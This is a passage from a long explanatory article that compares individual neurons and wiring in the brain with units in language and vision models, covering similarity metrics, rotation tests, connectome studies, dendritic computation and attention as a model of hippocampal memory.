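A simpler possibility is that a network that learns both arithmetic and grammar uses different neurons for them because they require different calculations, even if sharing neurons would do no harm. The comparison with evolution, in which bats and birds developed wings separately, is also imperfect, because language models learn from text that people wrote. That text reflects how people separate subjects such as mathematics and gossip, although it contains no map of the brain.

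Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training otherwise identical models under different conditions. If saving energy matters, penalising neural activity should make the groups more distinct. If interference matters, models trained on texts that mix grammar, physics and motives should separate these subjects more than models trained on each subject in its own documents.

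## Direct comparisons of brain activity and model activity

Researchers can compare brains and models more directly than Han and colleagues did. They give a model the same sentences or pictures that a person or monkey saw, and measure how well the model's activity matches the brain's. They often find a close match, but the most common methods would give the same score whether or not any neurons in the model resembled neurons in the brain.

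### Predictions and distances

The most common method is linear prediction. For each brain cell or recording site, researchers predict the response from a weighted sum of the activity of many model neurons. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the procedure behind Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models. For each site in a monkey's visual cortex, the researchers choose the weights using 90% of the images, then predict the responses to the remaining 10%. They do this ten times, testing on a different tenth of the images each time. The closer the predictions are to the real responses, the higher the model's score.

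The other main method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers calculate how much the responses of a population of neurons in the brain differ between each pair of inputs, do the same for the model, and check whether the two sets of differences agree. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* applies this method to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area that monkeys use to recognise objects. With 49 objects, there are 1,176 pairs to compare. The method doesn't require fitting weights to map the model onto the brain, and the two can have different numbers of neurons.

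### What a rotation hides

Suppose two neurons respond to a face and a house. The numbers below are invented and show each neuron's activity relative to its resting level. The last column shows the same two points rotated 45 degrees around the origin.

| Stimulus | Original: neuron 1, neuron 2 | Rotated: neuron 1, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| House | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |

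In the original version, neuron 1 responds only to the face and neuron 2 only to the house. After the rotation, neuron 1 is more active for the face and less active for the house, while neuron 2 responds equally to both. Neither is specialised for one stimulus any more. But the distance between the responses to the face and the house is 1.41 in both versions, so representational similarity analysis would find no difference between the versions.

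Linear prediction also cannot distinguish dedicated neurons from mixed ones. Multiplying each rotated neuron's activity by 0.71 and adding the results gives 1 for the face and 0 for the house, matching the original neuron 1. A model with only mixed neurons could therefore perfectly predict the activity of a brain with only dedicated ones.

Shah and Khosla (2025) make the same criticism of both methods in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*. Most published claims of similarity between brains and models rely on one of these methods, so they provide no evidence about specialised neurons. They can still show that a brain and a model distinguish the same things.

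### Matching neurons one by one

To compare individual neurons, researchers need a measure that changes when the axes rotate. The simplest option is to pair each neuron in one network with a different neuron in the other, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total correlation. This works only if the networks are the same size. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removed that restriction by letting a neuron split its match among several partners, while giving every neuron in a network equal weight.

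Counting every neuron equally prevents a large network from scoring high against many different networks just because it has more neurons to match. Suppose network X has three neurons, network Y has three others that are uncorrelated with them, and network Z has copies of all six. If each neuron in X were matched to the most similar neuron in Z, X and Z would get a perfect score of 1. So would Y and Z, although X and Y have nothing in common. Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in X.

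Khosla and Williams used this score to compare pairs of image-recognition networks while gradually rotating the axes of one network. The score fell steadily as the axes turned, even when the networks differed in design or training images. Individual neurons in separately trained networks are therefore more alike than expected by chance, which agrees with the work on neurons matched between models.

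In a separate comparison, Khosla and Williams tested four vision models against brain scans of four people who had seen the same 1,000 pictures. Linear prediction gave similar scores to every pairing of model and brain region, while soft matching gave different ones. All four models had learned to recognise objects, and they matched the brain's object-recognition pathway better than two other visual pathways. Convolutional networks matched it better than vision transformers did. But Khosla and Williams didn't rotate any axes in this comparison, so it doesn't show that a model's own neurons match the brain better than random mixtures of them would.

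### Do a language model's own axes match the brain?

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared 12 language models with functional MRI scans of nine people who had read up to 627 sentences. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers kept 273 voxels that responded strongly and reliably to language.

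In one study, researchers matched each voxel to the model unit whose activity correlated with it most closely on some sentences, then measured the correlation on the others. They repeated this after rotating the model's axes at random. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

| What the model was compared with | Correlation after random rotation | Correlation with the model's own axes |
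|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Brain scans, first set of sentences | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Brain scans, second set | 0.052 | 0.071 |

The differences are small, but all 12 models matched the brain less well after rotation in both sets of sentences. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and in every model it matched the brain better than the original axes did. They call a language model's axes "partially canonical" because the axes match the brain better than random ones but less well than the best ones.

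The match with the brain is weak in absolute terms, since a correlation of 0.071 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in a voxel's response. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the scans, and a single unit shouldn't be expected to predict much of a voxel's activity. Even so, these results can't be used to identify a model neuron that does the same job as a patch of cortex.

It is surprising that the axes mattered, because the units were coordinates of the residual stream, which lacks the usual reason for a privileged basis. When the researchers compared models with each other, the original axes had almost no advantage over random ones before training, but the advantage grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. The MLP neurons that feed into the residual stream may also make its original axes special.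 If so, MLP neurons might match the brain better than these units did, but the experiment didn't test them.

De Varda and colleagues fitted linear models to read properties such as grammatical correctness or the pleasantness of a word's meaning from each language model's activity. With the original axes, a few units had most of the weight, but after a random rotation the weight was more evenly spread. The concentration of weight on the original axes could reduce interference between different kinds of information, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, though De Varda's team didn't test whether it does.

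The brain's sensory areas may have more meaningful axes than its language areas. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked whether the preferences of individual neurons are arbitrary. According to de Varda and colleagues, later work by Khosla's group found that the original axes of sensory cortex and of vision networks come much closer to the best possible alignment than those of language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may need more mixing because the same activity has to represent word endings, grammar and meaning at once.

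### A voxel is not a neuron

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) points out that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A scan can therefore show that a patch of cortex responds more strongly to some stimuli than to others, but not how many of its neurons do.

Suppose a voxel has 300,000 cells. If 0.5% of them each fire ten extra spikes per second when the person reads about a dog, the voxel produces 15,000 extra spikes per second. It produces the same number if every cell fires 0.05 extra spikes per second. The first code is sparse and the second is as dense as possible, but the two would look much the same in a scan.

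Brain scans also detect preferences more easily when neighbouring cells share them. If cells for dogs, anchors and weddings are mixed together, as cells with different preferences are in the hippocampus, their activity averages out within a voxel. When the rotation test compares a model's units with brain scans, the result therefore depends on how cells are arranged in the cortex as well as on what each cell responds to. Researchers could test the cells themselves by applying the same method to single-cell recordings from patients listening to stories and comparing them with MLP neurons.

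### Same category, different responses

Even when a model unit and a patch of cortex prefer the same category, they may respond differently to individual pictures. A unit counts as face-selective whether it responds only to faces or responds to everything but slightly more to faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested how much this matters by using the same localiser images for people and for 36 trained vision models. They found units in the models that preferred faces, bodies or scenes.

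They then compared average responses to 515 other photographs. The face-selective areas of different people agreed almost perfectly, with a median correlation of 0.98 after correcting for noise. The best model's face-selective units fell 0.32 short of that. The gaps were 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes, and even larger for population geometry. Stricter thresholds and a different localiser didn't close the gaps.

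The selective units also contributed little to linear prediction. When Dipani and Ratan Murty removed them, the remaining units could still predict the brain's category-selective areas, and the selective units alone weren't enough. So a vision model can have face-selective units and predict the brain's face area well without those units being the reason. This weakens the case for treating matching labels, such as "face neuron" or "noun neuron", as evidence that a brain and a model work alike. But the study compared brain scans with vision models, so its result doesn't directly concern single cells or language.

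### Predicting the model from the brain

Researchers usually use linear prediction in only one direction, to predict brain activity from model activity. A model can do this well even if most of what it represents has no counterpart in the brain. For example, if some brain cells respond only to an object's shape, while half of a model's units respond to shape and half to texture, the model's activity can predict the response of every cell, but the cells' activity can predict only the units that respond to shape.

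Muzellec and Kar therefore ran the test in reverse, using cells in macaque IT cortex to predict the units of vision models. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), they report that the models predicted the cells much better than the cells predicted the models, even for models that explain about half of the variation in the cells' responses.

In August 2026, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski showed in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that training can reduce this asymmetry. They used recordings from 168 sites in IT cortex and a vision model that learned from unlabelled images. During training, they added a penalty that pushed the model to concentrate its activity in fewer independent patterns. The brain recordings could then explain 29% of the variation in the model's units, up from 12%.

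They combined the two directions in a single score:

score = 2 × F × R / (F + R)

The score is 2FR / (F + R), where F is the percentage explained when the model predicts the brain and R is the percentage explained when the brain predicts the model. For example, an F of 60% and an R of 12% give a score of 20%. The score rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in F as modest, but these rounded figures imply that F fell from roughly 60% to about 33%. The asymmetry therefore shrank partly because the model became worse at predicting the brain.

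R could also have improved because a model with fewer independent patterns is easier to predict from any set of signals. If all its units did the same thing, one well-placed electrode might be enough to predict them all. The result would be more convincing if brain activity predicted the new model better than an unrelated set of signals did.

The number of recording sites limits the reverse test too. A few hundred sites sample a tiny part of IT cortex, so a model unit may have a close counterpart that nobody recorded. Because the reverse test also uses weighted sums, a successful prediction doesn't mean a matching cell exists.

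### How similar are two brains?

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for comparing models with brains. It extends Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, by also requiring that the machine's internal activity differ from a brain's no more than one brain's activity differs from another's. A perfect match would be the wrong standard because no two brains are identical.

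Suppose the activity of one monkey's cells predicts the activity of another's with a corrected correlation of 0.60, and a model predicts that same activity with one of 0.54. The model does 90% as well as another monkey's brain, although 0.54 looks mediocre on its own. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% on some common tests of monkey and human vision. Models remain far below that level in other areas, such as part of the monkey's frontal cortex.

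Researchers can choose any measure of similarity for the test, so what passing it implies depends on the measure. A model that passes with linear prediction might have no neurons like the brain's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a stricter test that allows only the kinds of mapping needed to align one animal's brain with another's. It would be unfair to demand a one-to-one match from a model if two brains need some mixing of neurons to line up. But if they need very little, a model that requires a lot of mixing isn't very brain-like.

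### Layers and timing

Recordings from electrodes on the surface of the cortex can also show when the brain's activity resembles a model's. Goldstein and colleagues recorded people as they listened to a 30-minute story, and used each layer of GPT-2 XL to predict the brain activity around each word. In language areas, particularly Broca's area in the frontal lobe, deeper layers best predicted later activity, so the order of the model's layers corresponded to the order of events in the brain.

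The two sequences may arise in different ways. Each layer of a transformer has its own neurons, whereas the same group of brain cells can go through several stages in turn. Deeper layers also tend to include more information from the surrounding text, so the result might mean only that the brain also takes time to combine a word with its context. That would be a real similarity in the order of processing, but not evidence that the neurons or connections match.

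*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment by Goldstein and colleagues. They used vectors from Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, to predict brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. Vectors from an early stage of the model, which reflected the sound, best predicted activity in areas for hearing and producing speech. Vectors from a later stage, which reflected words in context, best predicted activity in higher language areas. Both kinds predicted brain activity much better than simple labels for speech sounds or parts of speech.

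### Predicting the brain from sparse features

A language model's activity can predict a voxel's activity without revealing what the voxel responds to. Lepori and colleagues tried to identify this using features from a sparse autoencoder. They used existing scans of eight people who had listened to 200 sentences, and also measured each sentence's surprisal, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability.

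The sparse features predicted voxel activity about as well as the model's full activity did, with an average of only 18 features per voxel. Some voxels responded more to sentences about emotions and less to descriptions of places. A group of previously unexplained voxels responded to sentences about people, and many of them lay in or near an area that helps people think about what others believe.

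For some voxels, though, surprisal alone predicted activity as well as surprisal and the model's features together. These voxels seemed to track how hard a sentence was to process rather than its specific content. The same was true of one of the five language areas, the middle frontal gyrus.

The autoencoder also arranged its 32,000 features from general to specific. The 128 most general features, 0.4% of the total, accounted for most of the match with brain activity. This suggests that brains and language models share some broad distinctions, such as people versus places. Either the brain has no counterparts for the model's thousands of more specific features, or voxels are too coarse to detect them. A few cells that respond to Jackie Chan, scattered among cells that respond to other things, would barely change a voxel's signal.

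These features, like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, are also patterns across many model neurons, so matching a feature to a voxel doesn't compare individual neurons in the model or the brain.

### The case for a shared population code

Nastase and colleagues make the most ambitious argument from this kind of evidence. They argue that brains and language models represent language in the same basic format, a population code, in which patterns across many neurons carry the information. In their view, grammar, meaning and sound correspond to different directions in one space rather than to separate systems.

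A simple linear mapping from a language model can predict the brain's activity for words that weren't used to fit the mapping. This also works across people. When pairs of epilepsy patients talked to each other, GPT-2's vectors captured activity that appeared in the speaker's brain just before a word and in the listener's brain just after it. Brain scans have also shown the whole language network responding to both grammar and word meaning, and recordings of single cells have found mixed preferences.

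Nastase and colleagues claim only that the brain and a language model share a format. They accept that successful linear prediction doesn't show that the two have the same architecture or algorithm.

But linear prediction can't establish the format either. In the face and house example, a model with mixed neurons perfectly predicts a brain with dedicated ones, so a brain with a separate group of cells for every feature could produce the same high scores as one with a fully distributed code. Overlap in scans is also weak evidence, because a voxel with separate cells for grammar and meaning would respond to both. The case for a shared format depends mainly on single-cell recordings, and their results conflict. Yan and Hayden found cells that responded to unrelated words, while Cai and colleagues found that most language cells reflected either grammar or meaning.

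Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that concept cells are another difficulty. They suggest giving language models sparser activity and a spatial layout to see whether more specialised neurons would appear. This seems a sensible experiment, and by proposing it they also concede that existing models lack something the brain has.

### Simpler explanations for a high score

Some critics doubt that a high score shows even a broad similarity. In 2024, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues examined a set of scans of people reading short passages, which many researchers had used to compare brains with language models. De Varda and colleagues later used the same scans. Choosing test sentences at random from these scans has the same flaw as choosing held-out words at random from one recording, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and the scanner signal changes slowly. Feghhi and colleagues showed that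 a feature encoding only which sentences were close together in time scored higher than the language models.

Untrained language models still had surprisingly high scores when neighbouring sentences were kept together in dividing the data, but sentence length and position in the passage fully explained those scores. For trained models, these two properties and fixed vectors for individual words explained most of the score. The model's use of context added only a little.

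Newer experiments deal with some of these problems. De Varda and colleagues kept whole passages out of the matching data, and the original axes still did better than random ones. Lepori and colleagues used sentences with the same number of words, and their predictions beat a control in which they deliberately mismatched the sentences and the model's activity. Goldstein and colleagues found that brain activity before a word carried information about it even after they removed the contribution of the preceding words.

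Simple properties could still explain part of what remains. If one model unit mainly tracks sentence length, rotating the axes will spread that information across many units, and a voxel that responds to length will then match each of them less well. The model's original axes could therefore have an advantage just because of sentence length. In the experiment by Lepori and colleagues, one of the most widely useful features tracked how many tokens a sentence had. Rare words split into more tokens, so the feature probably reflected how unusual the words were. The brain also responds to unusual words, so this is a real similarity, but a much shallower one than a shared code for meaning.

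Vision researchers have had a similar argument. Feather and colleagues discuss Malhotra and Bowers's claim that models predict IT cortex largely because both respond to the backgrounds of pictures. Feather and colleagues reply that IT cells do represent things other than an object's category, so a good model should too. This reply works if the cells and the model respond to backgrounds for the same reason, which population geometry can't always show. If every fish in a set of photographs is in blue water, a brain that recognises fish and a model that detects only blue will both group the same pictures together.

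Scores may also fail to distinguish good models from bad ones. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues tested nine designs, and all did well after training and fitting to brain data. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to brains or behaviour. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. The two models with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the measures that used brain recordings.

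Defenders can answer that different models predict the brain because they have all learned real properties of the same world. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* supports this. Across 162 models, the more often a model's internal dimensions recurred in other models, the better it predicted IT cortex (a correlation of 0.74). This makes the similarity less likely to be only a product of the method. But the result also relies on linear prediction, so it is evidence about what brains and models represent, not about whether single neurons represent it in the same way.

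## Physical wiring: connections, cells and learning

Similar activity in brains and transformers doesn't establish whether they are physically wired alike. A transformer's connections are easy to describe because engineers decide in advance which neurons can influence which. Researchers have to trace the brain's connections through thousands of thin slices of tissue, and have done this for only small pieces of mammalian cortex.

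### Who connects to whom

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers, each with 14,336 MLP neurons. Each token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, and every neuron in a layer takes all of them as input. The neurons are gated, so each has two sets of 4,096 input weights, plus 4,096 output weights that determine what it adds to the residual stream. That makes 12,288 weights per neuron and about 5.6 billion for all 458,752 neurons, or 70% of the model's weights.

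MLP neurons don't connect to each other directly. An earlier neuron influences a later one through the residual stream, and the strength of the influence depends on how well the earlier neuron's output weights line up with the later neuron's input weights. Suppose the stream has only three coordinates. Neuron A has output weights of (1, −1, 2), and two neurons in a later layer, B and C, have input weights of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0.5). Multiplying the lists coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 for A and B, and 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 for A and C. Activity in A therefore raises B's weighted sum and lowers C's. (The example leaves out attention and the rescaling of the vector before each block.)

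Every MLP neuron can influence every MLP neuron in later layers this way. Llama has about 102 billion such pairs but only 5.6 billion MLP weights, so training can't set the strength of each pair's connection separately. If training changes A's output weights so that A affects B more strongly, it will usually change A's effect on many other neurons too.

A cortical cell receives thousands of synapses, but from a small and particular set of cells, and its outputs are similarly selective. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe one mouse cell with 1,412 output synapses in the mapped tissue. Even if each synapse reached a different neuron, the cell would contact fewer than 2% of the 84,035 neurons that the team had separated from one another.

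Training a transformer changes the strength of its connections, but not which neurons can influence each other. In the brain, synapses also form and disappear, so learning can change a cell's partners. Transformers are more flexible in the short term, because attention recalculates for each text how much information passes from one word to another, whereas a cortical cell can't replace most of its partners in the time it takes to hear a sentence.

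### Maps of the cortex

In 1979, Francis Crick said it was useless to ask for things like "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. Two teams have since produced such wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for pieces of cortex about that size.

| | Human temporal cortex | Mouse visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of all kinds | 57,180 | More than 200,000 |
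| Neurons identified | 16,087 | 84,035 in the larger of two parts |
| Synapses detected | 150 million | 524 million |
| Neurons with recorded activity | None | About 75,900 |

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes tissue from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons had removed it to reach a damaged area in her hippocampus. The researchers cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to trace the cells from slice to slice. The tissue looked normal under an ordinary microscope, although the researchers can't exclude subtle effects of the epilepsy or its treatment.

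When a nerve fibre contacted another cell, it made only one synapse 96.5% of the time, and four or more about 0.1% of the time. But one cell made 53 synapses on a single neighbour, clustered at eight places where its fibre crossed the neighbour's branches. Of 2,743 neurons with at least 3,000 input synapses each, 39% had at least one partner that supplied seven or more of those synapses. The true figure is probably higher, because the software often breaks a long fibre into pieces and counts them as different partners.

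A cell with such a strong connection might matter individually to its partner, as it would in a localist code. But nobody recorded the activity of these cells before the surgery, so the map doesn't show whether strongly connected cells have anything in common.

Bae and colleagues filmed the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and photographed the same tissue. The slicing took 12 days and the photography about six months. People and software then made more than a million corrections to the traced cells, and by September 2024 the team had corrected the output fibres of 1,433 neurons. Even this map therefore covers only a small share of its neurons well, and all of them come from one mouse.

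### Cells that respond alike tend to connect

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used this map to test whether connected cells respond to similar things. They started with 148 cells whose output fibres people had carefully corrected in the map, and 4,811 cells that received synapses from them. Two cells can fail to connect because they are far apart, so the researchers also looked at cells whose branches came within 5 micrometres of a fibre but received no synapse from it.

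The cells that received a synapse responded more like the sending cell than these unconnected neighbours did. This "like-to-like" rule held within the primary visual cortex, within higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. To measure similarity, the researchers trained an artificial network to predict each cell's responses and compared the predictions for 250 new video clips. They got the same result when they compared the recorded responses.

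The artificial network also separated *what* each cell responded to from *where* in the visual field it responded. A cell's fibres tended to run near cells similar to it in both respects, but among the cells within reach, only similarity in what they responded to made a synapse more likely.

The rule is a tendency, and some of the effects are tiny. Cells with more similar responses had larger synapses, for example, but the correlation was only 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* confirmed the rule with other measures of similarity. It used 19 sending cells from the same mouse, so it doesn't show that the rule holds in other animals.

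It is also uncertain whether cells connect because they respond alike, or respond alike because one drives the other. A single synapse among thousands probably has little effect on a cell's responses, which makes the second explanation less likely for most pairs.

Ding and colleagues then trained an artificial network of 1,000 units, connected in loops, to classify images. After training, units with similar responses had stronger connections. Removing the connections between similar units lowered the network's accuracy more than removing equally strong connections at random. This is good evidence that brains and artificial networks can share a wiring rule, but the network was not a transformer, where MLP neurons in the same layer have no connections between them. Researchers could look for a similar rule across layers by testing whether neurons with stronger connections, calculated as for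 neurons A and B, also have more correlated activations.

### Does one cell correspond to one MLP neuron?

The codes used by brains and artificial networks can be compared without identical wiring, but only if their units are similar enough for a statement such as "this neuron responds to dogs" to mean much the same thing in both. Several physical differences make that doubtful.

A transformer uses the same weights at every token. When Llama reads 1,000 tokens, each MLP neuron produces 1,000 activations. A vision transformer likewise applies each neuron to every patch of an image, whereas the visual cortex has separate cells for different parts of the visual field. A detector for one kind of edge would therefore count as one neuron in the model but many cells in the brain, so it is misleading to compare the share of neurons that are specialised in each.

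Reusing neurons also changes how much features interfere with each other. If a text mentions an anchor and a wedding, a transformer has a separate vector for each word, and a neuron can be active for one and inactive for the other. The features interfere only if attention brings them together in the same vector. A person thinking about both has only one set of cells for the two concepts. Sharing neurons may therefore cause more interference in a brain than in a transformer, even if their neurons are equally polysemantic.

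An MLP neuron gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. In dendrites, the branches that receive a cortical cell's inputs, the effect of a synapse can also depend on activity at nearby synapses. This is largely because of NMDA receptors, molecules that let more current through when the voltage around them is already raised. For example, one active synapse might add 1 unit to the cell's voltage, while two active neighbours together add 5, so fixed weights cannot describe both cases.

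Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated single neurons are by training artificial networks to imitate simulated cells. Each network predicted from a cell's recent inputs whether the cell would spike in the next millisecond. The researchers began with a very simple model cell that adds up its inputs, lets their effect fade over time and spikes when the total reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit predicted this cell's spikes with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that spiking alone doesn't make a cell much more complicated than an artificial neuron, provided the artificial neuron can use inputs from the previous 80 milliseconds.

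The researchers then simulated a large cell from the rat cortex, including its dendrites. This time they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to imitate the cell with a score of 0.991. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that simulated human cells from the upper layers of the cortex are even harder to imitate than the corresponding rat cells.

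The networks in this work imitated a simulated brain cell rather than a real one, and the number of layers they needed depends partly on the kind of network and how well it was trained. For example, a network designed for sequences succeeded where a fully connected one failed. A popular summary, that one brain cell equals a deep network, therefore goes too far. The networks also had to predict the timing of spikes very precisely. Researchers who count a patient's spikes over 400 milliseconds discard most of that timing, so a simpler formula might be enough for the firing rates they report.

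Dendrites weaken the theoretical argument that features should line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues expect this because each neuron has its own nonlinearity, but if a dendritic branch has one too, features might line up with branches instead. A cell could have one branch that detects anchors and another that detects weddings, and its spikes would look polysemantic although each branch responded to one thing. The next cell receives only the spikes, so its input would still mix the two concepts. A cell like this could also combine a sound and a light as the exclusive-or task requires, without a separate cell for the combination.

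Most cortical neurons either excite their targets or inhibit them, whereas an artificial neuron can do both. Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimate that 67% of the synapses in the human sample are excitatory and 33% inhibitory. Neuron A in the earlier example raises B's weighted sum and lowers C's. If A is gated and its activation becomes negative, the two effects swap. A cortical cell can't fire at a negative rate, so the brain would need at least two cells to produce both effects and their reversal. This is another reason to score the two sides of a gated neuron separately.

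Cortical cells also come in many types. Chandelier cells, for example, contact other neurons at the start of the output fibre, a good place to stop a spike. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found 876 triangular cells in the deep layers of the human sample, most with one large branch that pointed in either of two opposite directions, and nobody knows why. All the MLP neurons in a model use the same formula and differ only in their weights, so none is specialised by its structure as a chandelier cell is. When researchers report the average selectivity of a group of cortical cells, they may be combining types with quite different functions.

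Finally, the brain releases chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and acetylcholine, which affect how strongly many cells respond and how easily their synapses change. A cell's selectivity can therefore depend on whether the patient is alert or drowsy, whereas an MLP neuron always produces the same activation for the same input vector. Variation in a cell's selectivity is mainly a measurement problem, which researchers can reduce by recording the same cell in several sessions.

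### Feedback, learning and layout

Other differences rule out an ordinary transformer as a model of how the cortex develops and produces its responses, but the two could still end up encoding information in similar ways.

The cortex contains many feedback loops. Ding and colleagues traced connections from the primary visual cortex to higher areas and back. In a transformer, a token's vector passes through the layers once, from first to last, and the result can affect earlier layers only when the model takes the newly generated token as input. In the brain, feedback can make a cell respond first to a word's sound and a moment later to its meaning. Researchers who compare codes therefore have to choose a time window, and the same cell might match different MLP neurons in different windows.

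Transformers learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Suppose the network's output is 0.5 too low, and a hidden neuron is connected to the output with a weight of 2. The algorithm multiplies the error by this weight to get the hidden neuron's signal, 0.5 × 2 = 1, then changes each of the neuron's input weights in proportion to that signal and to the input. To learn this way, a synapse in the brain would need information about the strength of another synapse, on a different cell. It is much easier to see how a synapse could follow a local rule, such as Donald Hebb's proposal that connections between cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

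*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* treats it as an open question how the brain might implement back-propagation. One possible answer involves dendrites. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) built model cells that receive sensory input in one compartment and feedback from higher layers in another. This separation let the layers coordinate their changes, and the network learned to categorise images better than a single-layer network did. The result shows that the idea can work, though outperforming a single-layer network is an easy test.

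The learning rule probably matters less for comparing codes than it seems to, because different rules can evidently produce similar wiring. Ding and colleagues consider the mouse's like-to-like wiring consistent with Hebb's rule, but their artificial network developed the same pattern when they trained it with gradients, as engineers train transformers.

A more important difference is when learning happens. Concept cells can acquire new preferences within days or even during an experiment, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If a text introduces a new character, the model can track that person through attention, but it can't dedicate an MLP neuron to them. Any neuron that resembles a concept cell must have acquired its preference in training, so it is more likely to respond to a celebrity than to someone the user has just described.

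Layout is the easiest difference to remove. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) placed the units of a language model on a two-dimensional grid and trained the model to predict the next token while encouraging nearby units to respond alike. The units formed clusters that responded to different kinds of text, and these closely matched clusters observed in the human language system. *Topoformer* (2025) likewise reports brain-like layouts in a version of BERT, with little loss of performance.

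Some clustering was expected, since the training rewarded similarity between neighbouring units. But the model formed the same kinds of cluster as the brain, which is better evidence because the training didn't specify which kinds to form. Rathi and colleagues conclude that a single spatial objective drives the layout of the human language system. Their model shows that such an objective could be enough, but a brain that kept its fibres short and mostly connected similar cells might end up with the same clusters. Ordinary transformers process language well without any spatial layout, so the task doesn't require a brain-like arrangement.

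### Attention as a model of the hippocampus

The strongest argument for a similarity in mechanism involves attention rather than MLP neurons. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares transformers with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. This model moves around a grid and predicts what it will find next. For example, it sees a cat, moves north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it has learned how space is structured, it can predict that a step west leads back to the cat, although it has never taken that step.

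The model keeps a list of numbers, g, for its current location and updates it with each movement. It also stores what it has seen at each location. To make a prediction, it compares g with all the stored locations and combines the things it saw there, giving more weight to similar locations. After some simplification, the retrieved memory is

α(gGᵀ)X

where G contains the stored locations, X contains the things seen there and α is a constant. The corresponding formula for attention is

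softmax(gGᵀ / √d)X

where d is the number of coordinates in g. Softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the hippocampal model has stored a cat at (1, 0) and a dog at (0, 1), and its current location is (0.9, 0.1). The similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, so it retrieves a mix of 90% cat and 10% dog. Softmax can exaggerate this difference. For example, applying it after multiplying the similarities by 5 gives 98% cat and 2% dog. The two methods are otherwise the same.

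Whittington and colleagues had to change the transformer to get this match. In their version, attention compares only locations and retrieves only what was seen there, while an ordinary transformer mixes position and content in both steps. They also replaced the transformer's fixed position codes with codes that the model learns and updates as it moves. After training, some of these codes resembled the regular firing of grid cells.

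The researchers base the relationship on the mathematics, not on the grid-like responses that both systems have. The mathematics relates a modified transformer to a *model* of the hippocampus, so if the hippocampus works differently from the model, the link to the brain fails even though the equations still hold. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also compares attention to hippocampal memory, but limits the analogy to function rather than anatomy.

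The work does suggest another place to look for dedicated neurons, the hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues use an earlier proposal for how brain cells could carry out attention. Each "memory neuron" represents one stored memory, and its activity is that memory's softmax weight. Only a few memory neurons are active at a time. In simulations, they resembled place cells, hippocampal cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. This scheme is close to a localist code, and to the idea that hippocampal cells point to information stored elsewhere.

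In a language model, the equivalent of a memory neuron would be the attention weight on one earlier token. The model computes new weights for each text, so they don't permanently stand for any person or place. A concept cell for Jackie Chan, which responds to him in every story, is more like an MLP neuron in this respect. Cells that seem to respond to one remembered event are a better match for attention weights. The comparison is also harder to make for language, because people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand. If the brain uses something like attention for language, much of it must happen in the cortex, as Whittington and colleagues acknowledge.

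### Transformers with fewer connections

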